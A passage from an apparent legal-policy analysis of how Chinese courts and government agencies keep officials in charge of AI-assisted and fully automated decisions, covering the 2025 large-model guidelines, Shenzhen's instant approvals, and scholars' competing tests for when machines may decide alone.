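The University of Oxford's country profile of China lists tools for police, prosecutors, courts and defence lawyers, including one that predicts sentences. It describes training as neither mandatory nor systematic. A judge who doesn't know how a program calculates a sentence will struggle to explain why its result is wrong.

The court has kept its position as the technology has improved. Its president, Zhang Jun, told the National People's Congress in March 2026 that AI must stay "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). According to an AI-generated digest that Caixin attached to the report, Li Bin, a Beijing lawyer, wants judges to read the details of a case themselves and not rely on AI summaries, and also wants detailed guidelines on using AI in trials. Principle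 5 does not resolve her concern about summaries, since a judge who reads only the summary still makes the ruling.

AI agents, which plan their own steps and operate other software, make it harder to keep judicial decisions in judges' hands. In May 2026 the Shenzhen Intermediate Court and three research institutions published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026), a guide to using agents in court work. It supports using them for repetitive tasks such as serving documents, entering data and answering simple queries. The first risk it lists is that core judicial powers could be "hollowed out" (空心化) as they pass improperly to the software. If an agent sorts the evidence, picks the precedents and drafts the reasoning, the judge who signs the result has complied with principle 5 in form but may have had few real choices left to make. The guide is the work of a joint research group and is not binding.

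A newer document from the Supreme People's Court helps judges decide cases in which someone other than the court used AI. Issued in September 2026, it is the court's first guidance on disputes about AI and covers matters such as deepfakes, algorithmic price discrimination and accidents involving self-driving cars (Lv, 2026, *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*).

### The 2025 guidelines on large models in government

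The main document for agencies is the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning body, on 10 October 2025. The guidelines use "shall" throughout, but they describe themselves as a "basic reference" for government departments and set no penalties.

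The guidelines tell departments to define how they use large models and the limits of that use, and to keep the models in a "supportive" (辅助型) role. Unlike principle 5, they do not forbid a model to decide, and they do not specify who must make the decision that the model supports. Most of the uses they recommend leave room for an official. In law enforcement, for example, a model may record case data, look for leads, write case reports, find the legal basis and similar cases, and recommend how to handle the case, though an officer who accepted all of this output would have little left to do except sign.

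The rule on checking output applies only when departments serve the public and businesses, for instance by answering questions or helping with applications. Departments must then adopt suitable measures, such as manual review, live controls on what a model generates, or checking several models' answers against each other. A department could therefore reasonably argue that comparing the answers of three models meets the guidelines without manual review, although models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

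These checks are meant to keep the content accurate and protect the government's credibility. Suppose a resident asks a city's chatbot whether she qualifies for a housing subsidy, and it wrongly tells her that she does not. If she believes it and never applies, no official sees her case and a court has no decision to review. The guidelines require a prominent warning about the model's limits, which may prompt her to ask someone else, but they do not require the chatbot to connect her to a person.

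Under the guidelines, departments should assign safety and security duties to everyone involved in processing data, training models and applying them. This covers leaks and attacks well, but it does not settle who is responsible for a wrong decision prepared with the help of a model. The 2022 opinions place that responsibility on the person who makes the decision.

The guidelines could make human control harder by saying that counties and lower levels should, in principle, use the models of the government above them and not build their own. This saves money and keeps governments from building many separate, insecure systems, but it also repeats the arrangement that left Zhuhai's traffic police unable to change a fine set on the provincial platform. Departments must collect feedback from users and use it to improve the models, so a local officer could report a fault. But the guidelines set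 no deadline for repairing it and don't authorize the officer to override the model in the meantime.

Officials have some protection against being made to use AI. The guidelines warn departments against "forced or ineffective usage" as part of a campaign against pointless digital paperwork. An officer could cite this warning when a superior insists on a tool that doesn't work. This protection is weaker than a judge's right to stop using AI at any time, because the warning is guidance for departments and gives individual officers no rights.

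The guidelines also cannot relax a statutory requirement. If the police used a large model to sort camera records, Article 41 would still apply. As Shi Lidong reads that article, a person would have to review each record, even though the guidelines would allow a cross-check by other models for an ordinary chatbot.

### What an official has to do

Shenzhen's government has published a list of planned and current uses of AI in government, *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*. One entry describes a model for work-injury insurance. The model reads medical invoices and itemised bills and filters out treatment unrelated to the injury, so that staff can review claims faster. If a worker who hurt his back also claims for an eye test, the model should pick out the eye test.

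The effect of human involvement on such a claim depends on the verb in the rule.

| Word | What the claims officer must do | Where Chinese rules use it |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Remain in charge of the claim, with no set amount of checking | The 2022 opinions and the 2025 guidelines |
| Review | Compare the model's selection with the bill | Article 41 for camera records; one option in the 2025 guidelines |
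| Confirm | Approve each rejected item before the rejection takes effect | Neither the opinions nor the guidelines |
| Take over | Assess the bill without relying on the model | The draft rules on AI companions, but not the final version |

A duty to confirm can be weaker in practice than a duty to review, even though nothing happens until the officer confirms. The officer may simply click, but a proper review requires him to open the bill. A rule requiring both would protect the worker best, particularly if the officer had to note why the eye test was unrelated to the accident.

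Which items the officer reviews also matters. If he checks only those the model rejected, he can correct an error that harms the worker, such as the rejection of a legitimate physiotherapy claim, but he will miss one that harms the insurance fund, such as the approval of an unrelated treatment. The list gives preventing losses to the fund as one aim of the model, so staff might be told to concentrate on wrongful approvals.

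Shenzhen describes a more ambitious tool for labour disputes. It would offer about 500,000 parties and their representatives legal advice around the clock and generate suggestions for arbitration. A companion system would monitor hearings and identify cases at risk. "Assist" would cover help for both the worker and the authority handling the dispute, and a mistake in the shared material could mislead both.

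### Earlier guidance on discretion software

The idea that software assists officials, who make the decisions, is older than large models. In January 2019 the State Council's General Office told agencies to develop intelligent systems to support discretion in enforcement, including tools that show officers similar cases. The environment ministry followed with guidance in 2019 and 2021 that promoted electronic calculation of penalties. These are normative documents. Liu Xing, who collects them, finds that the systems' names often contain the word "assist".

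Liu Xing says officers nevertheless follow the machine because they trust it as neutral technology and because following it protects them from blame. A rule that leaves the final decision to the officer addresses neither reason. An officer who makes a mistake can still blame the software if he followed it, but has to justify himself if he overrode it.

Some systems also restrict what the human can do after a review. In the Nanjing police system of 2017, if superiors reject a proposed penalty, the officer can submit a new proposal but cannot change the result by ticking different circumstances. This prevents officers from adjusting the facts to get the fine they want, but it may also prevent them from correcting a box they ticked by mistake.

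Liu Xing proposes replacing general appeals to human judgment with a specific trigger for it. Software would compare each penalty with those in similar cases, and if the difference exceeded a set limit, the agency would have to switch to a human decision. Officials could also step in on their own initiative. There are precedents for such checks. A 2017 technical guide for online government services already required monitoring for abnormal uses of discretion, and Nanjing's environmental bureau ran a calculating system alongside decisions made in meetings, so that each could reveal errors in the other.

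The trigger measures consistency, so it would flag a factory's fine that was ten times the usual amount. It would not have flagged the Zhuhai fines, because every driver paid the same 500 yuan, and it cannot detect other mistakes that the software makes consistently. The Nanjing bureau's second track is better in this respect, provided that the people in the meeting do not see the computer's figure first.

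### Enforcement supervision and AI ethics

The State Council has issued one recent instrument of higher rank in this area, its 44-article regulations on supervising administrative law enforcement, which took effect on 1 February 2026 (Xinhua, *China issues regulations on supervision over administrative law enforcement*, 2025). As administrative regulations, they bind both ministries and local agencies. Xinhua's report lists their aims as strict, procedure-based, impartial and civil enforcement, and does not mention AI.

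A camera fine is administrative enforcement, so supervisors of an agency under these regulations have good reason to ask how it reviews its records. This supervision suits automated systems because a supervisor can examine thousands of fines together, while a court usually sees one. But supervising an agency is different from requiring a person to review each case.

The ethics and technical documents on AI are guidance, so an agency that ignored any of them would not break a law for that reason alone. In May 2026 TC260, the standards committee behind the national standard on automated decisions, issued version 1.0 of its guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications, according to the law firm Han Kun's *新法规目录* (2026), a list of new rules. Three days later the national standards authorities approved eight technical documents on AI, including one on how AI agents connect with each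 other, and labelled these as guidance too.

Individual regulators are also issuing guidance for their own fields. The National Medical Products Administration (2026), which regulates drugs, sent its provincial counterparts opinions on using AI in their work. Like the large-model guidelines, these opinions cannot relax statutory requirements.

### Local legislation

Local people's congresses can pass binding rules, and several are working on rules for AI. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state news magazine Liaowang, describes local legislation in places such as Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Jiangsu as early exploration for future national rules on AI safety.

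Much of this legislation is about industry. In July 2021, Shenzhen published a draft regulation on promoting its AI industry, which emphasised local technical standards. Liu Xing also welcomed the city's plan for an AI ethics committee, which could help test the software that agencies use. Such testing examines the system in advance and leaves individual decisions to whatever procedure the agency already has.

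The title of Jiangsu's draft also mentions promoting the AI industry. The Yangtse Evening News's *事关江苏人工智能产业发展* (2026) reports that the province's legislature gave the draft a first reading in July 2026, scheduled a second for November and planned to adopt it in early 2027. The draft does not bind any agency until it is adopted. The public consultation, open until 31 October, asked about developing the industry.

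Even a strong local rule would have limited reach. If Jiangsu required human confirmation of every automated penalty, its own agencies would have to comply, but the province could not order a central ministry to change a national platform. A local officer might then be legally required to correct a result but unable to do so on the platform.

A requirement to keep a manual channel would be easier to meet locally, since it mainly needs a staffed counter. Liu Xing argues that people who cannot manage digital services, such as older people without the skills to use a health code, should have a right to human intervention. A counter would help people who cannot get into the system, but it would not be enough for someone who has received a wrong automated decision, because the clerk may be relying on the same software.

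### The national AI law

China still had no unified national AI law in early November 2026, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported after a briefing by the National Development and Reform Commission. The authorities intended to speed up work on basic, comprehensive legislation.

The Chinese authorities have been working towards an AI law for more than three years. The State Council announced the project a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and by August 2023 scholars were already discussing an expert draft in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The State Council's plan for 2024 still included preparing to submit a draft "AI law" to the Standing Committee, according to the Beijing Lawyers Association's *人工智能对律师法律服务的影响* (2024).

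The wording has since become less definite. The State Council's 2026 plan calls for faster "comprehensive legislation" on the "healthy development" of AI. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists AI legislation among the preparatory projects, which the responsible bodies are to research and draft, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allow. It is not among the 15 bills listed for further review or the 19 listed for a first reading. Those 19 include the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, so new statutory rules on camera fines are much closer than a general law on AI.

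The Standing Committee session that ended on 6 November ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). However, none of the laws named in that report deals with AI within China.

No official draft appears to be public, so nobody outside the drafting bodies can say whether the law will require a person to make the decision when the state uses AI. The available drafts are by scholars and have no official standing. Legal Daily interviewed the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin about what the legislation should contain in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), and the headline summarizes the experts' advice as putting innovation and development in a prominent place. That priority would still allow a strict rule for government agencies, which make up a small part of the AI market, but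 it makes a costly general duty of human review less likely.

Such a rule could also come in separate legislation. The State Council's plan, as Zhi summarises it, includes legislation on important uses of AI as well as on data, computing power and algorithms. For an officer in Zhuhai, the rule's legal rank would matter as much as its wording, because a law or an administrative regulation could oblige the ministry and the province to build an override into their software, while another set of guidelines would leave the decision to them.

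## Decisions made without any official: legal authority and limits

In Shenzhen's "instant approvals" (秒批), software compares an application with preset rules and government data and issues the result without an official looking at it. Chinese scholars use them as a standard example of a fully automated decision. Since no statute gives agencies general authority to decide this way, scholars disagree about what legal basis such a system needs and which decisions it must not make.

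### How an instant approval works

Suppose a 23-year-old graduate called Zhou wants to move her household registration (户籍) to Shenzhen. This official record ties people to a place and affects which public services they can use there. The city introduced fast eligibility approval for new graduates in 2018 and extended it to all categories of skilled newcomers in 2019, according to journalist Cheng Yuanzhou 程远州 (2024).

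The city's human resources bureau set out the conditions for graduates in *2018年度接收普通高校应届毕业生业务指南* (2018). Zhou needed a full-time college qualification or higher, good health, no criminal record and no involvement in banned organisations. She could apply herself or through an employer or agent, normally within two years of graduating. She uploaded scans of her documents and had to meet every condition when she submitted them.

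The system then compared her data with the preset rules and completed the eligibility check without human intervention, according to Wang Bin 王宾's (2023) study of legal controls on government algorithms, *自动化行政中算法的法律控制*. If everything matched, it approved her eligibility. She still needed a place in the city's registration quota and a transfer by the police, and as late as 2023 she had to take documents to a police office. The whole process took at least a week.

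On 22 May 2024 the city moved all these steps online, at first for recent graduates and students returning from abroad (Shenzhen Government Online's *SZ offers one-stop efficient service for talent introduction and household registration* (2024)). Cheng reports that in trials a qualified applicant could finish in as little as half an hour. Even at this speed, a police officer may still take part in the transfer. The evidence for full automation is clearest for the eligibility check.

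A program could also check most of the city's conditions for other skilled newcomers. Under the 2016 rules excerpted in *人才引进迁户核准条件*, a person with a bachelor's degree qualifies up to the age of 45, and a person who completed a shorter college course qualifies up to 35. But a visiting scholar who has spent a year abroad must also have "achieved certain results" (取得一定成果), and a program cannot determine what counts as a result by checking a database.

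The rules also admit "high-level talent" recognised by the city. Fu Chuangyu 伏创宇 (2025), in *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构*, a study of when the law should permit full automation, points out that a government department has to recognise the person first. The software only checks for the certificate. An official has already made the difficult decision, so an applicant who disagrees with it needs to challenge the department.

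There appears to be no reliable public count of the services Shenzhen approves this way. Li Qing describes the method as common for permits, public services, simple certificates and ratings. Another example is registering a one-person business, where the system compares the proposed name with a list of banned names, the address with an official database and the line of business with a menu, and checks the applicant's identity by face recognition.

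Other cities have published criteria for choosing suitable services. Xi'an's 2023 guidance, which Fu quotes, favours simple matters such as renewals and changes, where the data are available electronically, the standards are clear and nobody has to inspect a site. Dezhou, in Shandong, limits automatic approval mainly to repetitive work that needs no subjective judgement, and to applicants who choose it.

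### Applications that do not match

If a shared database has Zhou's name wrong, the software may find no degree even though she has one. The published accounts describe successful applications in much more detail than failed ones. No national rule appears to require that every failed match go to an official.

Agencies must give reasons when they refuse a permit, but a message that the applicant "does not meet the conditions" would hardly help her discover that a misspelled name led to the refusal. She would need to know which condition she failed and which database the result came from.

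Company names are harder because the legal standard is vague. National rules forbid names that harm the public interest or offend public morals. Agencies have turned these standards into interpretive rules and lists of restricted words, so that software can block a name immediately. Fu cites a 2018 case from Xi'an in which a system rejected a company's new name as potentially misleading. An applicant may accept an automated procedure and still object to the way it tests a name, so Fu wants the system to display an explanation of its method beforehand. This would help a company choose another name, but not keep a harmless one that contains a restricted word.

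Mistakes in Beijing's health app were often slow to correct. Its "pop-up 3" marked people whom the system had linked to a place or person with an infection risk. Wang Bin notes that they could not clear the mark by submitting evidence in the app. They had to appeal to staff, which often took a long time, and meanwhile the mark seriously disrupted their lives.

A safer design would let software approve applications that match and refer the rest to an official. Most applicants would still get an instant answer, and staff would spend their time on cases where the data might be wrong.

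### Li Qing's test of legal authority

In a 2023 study, Li Qing asks whether a system exceeds the authority the legislature has already given the agency. Li considers whether the software replaces officials or only assists them, and whether it interferes with people's rights in a new way.

An agency may introduce an automated system after its own review if the system only assists officers and creates no new interference. Software that suggests a penalty is one example. Li Qing compares it to an expert whom officers can consult in every case, but warns that officers may grow lazy and stop judging for themselves.

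Some systems that assist officials also affect rights in a new way. Li Qing accepts lower-level rules as a legal basis for cameras, but would require at least a local regulation for the traffic police's app because it also restricts drivers' procedural rights. On this view, the Ministry of Public Security's 2020 rule ranks too low to authorize self-service fines.

A system that replaces officials in granting benefits needs only the applicant's consent. Zhou gives the city access to her data and in return submits fewer documents. Li Qing does not think the city can skip consent under the PIPL's exception for statutory duties, because staff could do the same work by hand.

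Systems that replace officials in imposing burdens need new authority from the legislation that created the power. For example, a ministry could not issue a circular letting software impose a penalty created by national law. Li Qing found only a few systems of this kind, such as Singapore's electronic road pricing.

This test is convincing for burdens but less so for refusals. Zhou may have agreed to a quicker approval without expecting a machine to reject her. Treating the whole system as beneficial hides this difference, so it would be better to apply the test to each result. Consent could then support automatic approvals but not necessarily automatic refusals.

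Consent is also a weaker legal basis than it appears. Li Qing rejects it for the traffic app because few users will read two documents with dozens of clauses, and fewer will understand them. Zhou is unlikely to be more careful. Her consent is easier to defend if she can still apply at a counter, a choice that Hangzhou's regulation on digital city management protects. Without that choice, consent means little, as in Fu's example of health codes, which were voluntary in name although people needed them to travel, work and see a doctor.

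Shi would rely less on consent. He thinks that agencies should not force people to use immature systems, but that digital government would lack the data it needs if every use required permission. He would instead control how agencies use the software, with human intervention as the main safeguard. Shi thus gives human review a larger role than Li Qing does, because it would protect people who never agreed to automation.

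### Germany's section 35a and Zhang Qingbo's limits

Chinese proposals often start from section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act. The section allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion is a choice between outcomes, such as a fine of 200 or 500 yuan. A margin of judgement is leeway in deciding whether a vague condition applies.

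German scholars disagree about what kind of legal provision is enough to authorize full automation. Li Qing reports that some would accept government regulations and municipal bylaws as well as statutes. Fu, citing a German textbook, explains that section 35a is a general rule, so a special statute can override its ban on fully automating discretionary decisions.

Zhang cites the German provision to support his proposed ban on automated detention and discretion, which he extends to cases with a margin of judgement. He argues that a program built around typical cases is poor at recognising small but important differences between people and cannot consider whether its result is fair.

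Drawing on German scholarship, he adds that automatic decisions are suitable only if they do not involve third parties. The consent theory has another gap here, because one person's consent cannot cover others. If software approves a noisy restaurant, the owner has consented, but the neighbours have not and may have had no chance to object.

Zhou's degree check would pass Zhang's test, but the Zhuhai traffic fine would fail it because the law let officers decide the amount. According to Fu, Zhuhai's intermediate court found a 500-yuan fine unlawful in 2015 because the police had not considered all the relevant circumstances.

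The limit is harder to apply to rules that only look mechanical. A court in Taizhou, Jiangsu, held that a car runs a red light even if only part of it crosses the stop line, because it already affects pedestrians on the adjoining road. Fu uses this case to argue that if software were barred from making any value judgement, almost nothing could be automated. The objection is sound, but Zhang's limit can still hold if it applies only to judgements that remain open in the individual case. Once a court or agency has settled what "crossing the line" means, software can apply that meaning.

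### Fu Chuangyu's stricter rule for machine learning

Fu criticises Li Qing for asking only whether a system exceeds its legal authority. Requiring the original lawmaker to approve each burdensome system would be expensive and slow, and it would not show whether the system works well. Fu wants the required authority to depend on how the software reaches its result.

Informed consent is normally enough to allow a decision without any official if the law leaves the agency no choice or an official has already made the important assessment. The legislature could still make automation compulsory when the effect on people is small and the gain in efficiency is large.

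Software that applies an agency's own scale or interpretation to a case needs a legal basis. Fu would let the State Council or the responsible ministry provide that basis by interpreting an existing law. This avoids a new statute for every program, but it gives agencies considerable control over their own authority. For example, the ministry that runs the police platform could itself declare that the law permits the platform.

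Fu is much stricter about machine learning, in which a program derives its method from past data instead of following rules that people have fully written out. Such a program may overlook individual circumstances or repeat bias in the data. Fu would therefore require a statute to state the purpose of the automation, the decisions it covers, the procedure, the means of human intervention and the risk assessment. Fu expects legislatures to allow machine learning sooner for permits and benefits than for penalties.

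| What the software does alone | Li Qing | Fu | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a permit by matching records | Needs consent | Needs informed consent, or a legal basis instead | Allowed if the rule leaves no discretion |
| Imposes a fine whose amount the law fixes | Needs authority from the law that created the power | Needs informed consent, or a legal basis instead | Allowed, with a right to refuse above a threshold |
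| Chooses a fine using the agency's scale | Needs authority from the law that created the power | Needs a legal basis, possibly by interpretation | Not allowed |
| Chooses a fine by machine learning | Needs authority from the law that created the power | Needs a detailed statute with safeguards | Not allowed |

In 2023, Wang Bin found no Chinese example of a self-learning system making decisions without an official. Two years later, Fu tested one such system, the Chinese language model DeepSeek, on a real case from Baiyin, a city in Gansu. A small company had stored about 4,000 tonnes of coal in the open without controlling the dust, but had then cleaned up. DeepSeek suggested a fine of 65,000 yuan, while the environmental bureau had imposed 48,000. Fu considers the two figures fairly close, but the model's fine was about 35 per cent higher, which would matter to a small company. A single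 case cannot show which amount was fairer.

Fu would treat a decision as void if the agency did not obtain the required consent. Courts have been more lenient about missing notice. In a 2017 case, the police platform automatically marked a car as due for scrapping, and the vehicle office cancelled its plates without notifying the owner. Shenzhen's intermediate court called this a slight procedural breach and let the decision stand. Fu objects that the court treated whether automation was permissible at all as a minor procedural defect.

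### Due process and the right to be heard

Due process (正当程序) requires an agency to tell people what it intends to do, let them respond and give reasons. Wang Pan 王潘 (2025), in *正当程序框架下的算法行政*, finds that automated decisions strain this principle because they can be self-learning, opaque and extremely fast. Speed causes the most obvious problem, because if a program refuses Zhou within a second, she has no chance to explain the misspelled name first.

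An agency can solve this without assigning an official to every case. Zhang would have the system pause before an unfavourable decision, show the person the facts, evidence and legal basis, and set a deadline for replying. Software can do all of that, but it is less suited to considering the reply, because a person may misunderstand the system's questions or have an explanation that fits none of its fields. Zhang would therefore let people transfer to an official when they present their case.

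His argument is strongest for facts that nobody anticipated, because a preset rule cannot account for circumstances its designers left out. But it supports human review only for people who have something to tell an official. A graduate whose application succeeds has no complaint, so due process alone does not require an official to check her file.

German law limits which decisions authorities may automate, but it also lowers some procedural protections for the automated decisions it allows. According to Fu, it lets authorities skip the prior hearing, use codes in the decisions and sometimes omit the reasons. Chinese scholars who use German law as a model but want both strict limits and full procedural rights are asking for more than it provides.

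Shi wants a manual channel to open when a person objects, the equipment fails or an official thinks it necessary. In a fully automated process, the third condition would work only if someone monitored the system. Otherwise officials would learn of an unusual case only if the person affected complained.

### The duty of full investigation

Shi derives another human duty from Article 14 of the Civil Servant Law, which requires civil servants to be diligent. He argues that civil servants who use automated equipment must still investigate a case fully and look for any important fact the record leaves out.

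Shi points to two German provisions that deal with this more directly, section 24 of the Administrative Procedure Act and section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. As he describes them, they require authorities to investigate and consider important facts that automated equipment has not recorded. China has no similar provision, so Shi has to rely on a general duty.

Lu Yafang's case shows why the duty would be useful. An official who had to investigate fully would have asked why her car had missed its inspections and could have learned that someone was unlawfully holding it.

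Article 14 regulates how civil servants handle cases, but it doesn't clearly require every case to have an official. Fu instead reads the article as a description of how agencies should perform their tasks. Fu sees no reason to insist on manual work if software can produce lawful, professional, fair and accountable decisions.

Fu's reading better answers whether full automation is possible at all. Shi's is better for partly automated decisions, his main subject, because an official is already involved and can investigate. In a fully automated system, the duty of diligence could still apply to the staff who choose, test and maintain the software. Staff who know that a database contains misspelled names and let the refusals continue can hardly be called diligent.

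Investigation is more necessary when software predicts facts than when it only matches records. Zhang would require staff to confirm a self-learning system's prediction with evidence. For example, a program might calculate from violations at similar factories that a factory has probably broken pollution rules. That is a good reason to inspect the factory, but it does not prove that it broke the rules.

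### Whether software treats people more equally

The main argument against requiring an official is that people are inconsistent. Two graduates with the same degree and age might get different answers from a helpful clerk and a strict one, while a program would give them the same answer. Officials can also favour friends or become tired, unlike a program. Fu argues that automation limits arbitrary decisions and applies an agency's scales equally. Fu adds that officials can also make rigid decisions if they follow a fixed scale and ignore individual circumstances.

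This is a serious reason to prefer rule-bound software for simple cases. But the equality such software offers depends on the rule and on how programmers code it. Wang Bin describes an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote software to enforce traffic law. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third received a detailed written specification. The programs differed substantially, even within the same group. In Colorado, a benefits system introduced in 2004 made many thousands of wrong decisions, often because programmers had distorted the rules when coding them.

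Local scales also differ, and software that followed each one perfectly would reproduce the difference. Fu quotes the grounds on which police in Hunan and Anhui revoke a speeding driver's licence. A first-time offender who drove at 200 kilometres an hour on an expressway with a limit of 120 could lose his licence in Hunan. The grounds Fu quotes from Anhui would not cover him, because they require double the limit or a second serious offence.

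Fu accepts that someone who objects to a rigid automated decision can have the agency re-examine the case manually. Shi and Zhang also see a use for human review when a person objects, so their disagreement with Fu is narrower than it first appears. But Fu does not think the possibility of a mistake justifies involving an official in every case.

Wang Bin supports a check that does not depend on objections. Agencies would have officials decide a random sample of similar cases, and the public could compare those results with the software's. The idea comes from the American scholars David Engstrom and Daniel Ho. If the results differed, the agency would have to find out whether the officials or the software was wrong, so the check could reveal inconsistent officials as well as faulty software. Most applications would still be decided automatically.

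### Proposals for an administrative code

China has no general administrative procedure law, so it lacks an obvious place for a rule like section 35a. Fu proposes that a future administrative code, or a code of administrative procedure, set general rules on full automation. Under this proposal, the code would be open to the technology but cautious, and its requirements would vary with the kind of decision. Special laws could then make rules for particular fields.

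Li Qing describes another view, that the authority should begin in special laws and move into a general law once one exists. Li Qing prefers special laws for burdensome systems because they let agencies introduce automation gradually. A code would be more useful for protections that every applicant needs, such as a manual channel after a failed match, because each field would otherwise have to create its own.

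The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 does not include an administrative code or a general administrative procedure law among the bills for review or the preparatory projects. The authorities published the plan on 11 May along with the State Council's, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). The legislature is still willing to pass codes in other areas, since it passed an Ecological Environment Code this year.

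Special laws are moving faster. The plan includes a first reading of a revised Tax Collection and Administration Law. That law is a natural place to regulate automated decisions, because Fu counts personal income tax among the fields that already use them. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would give self-service fines the higher legal basis that Li Qing says they lack. Neither revision would help a graduate like Zhou, whose application depends largely on Shenzhen's own rules.
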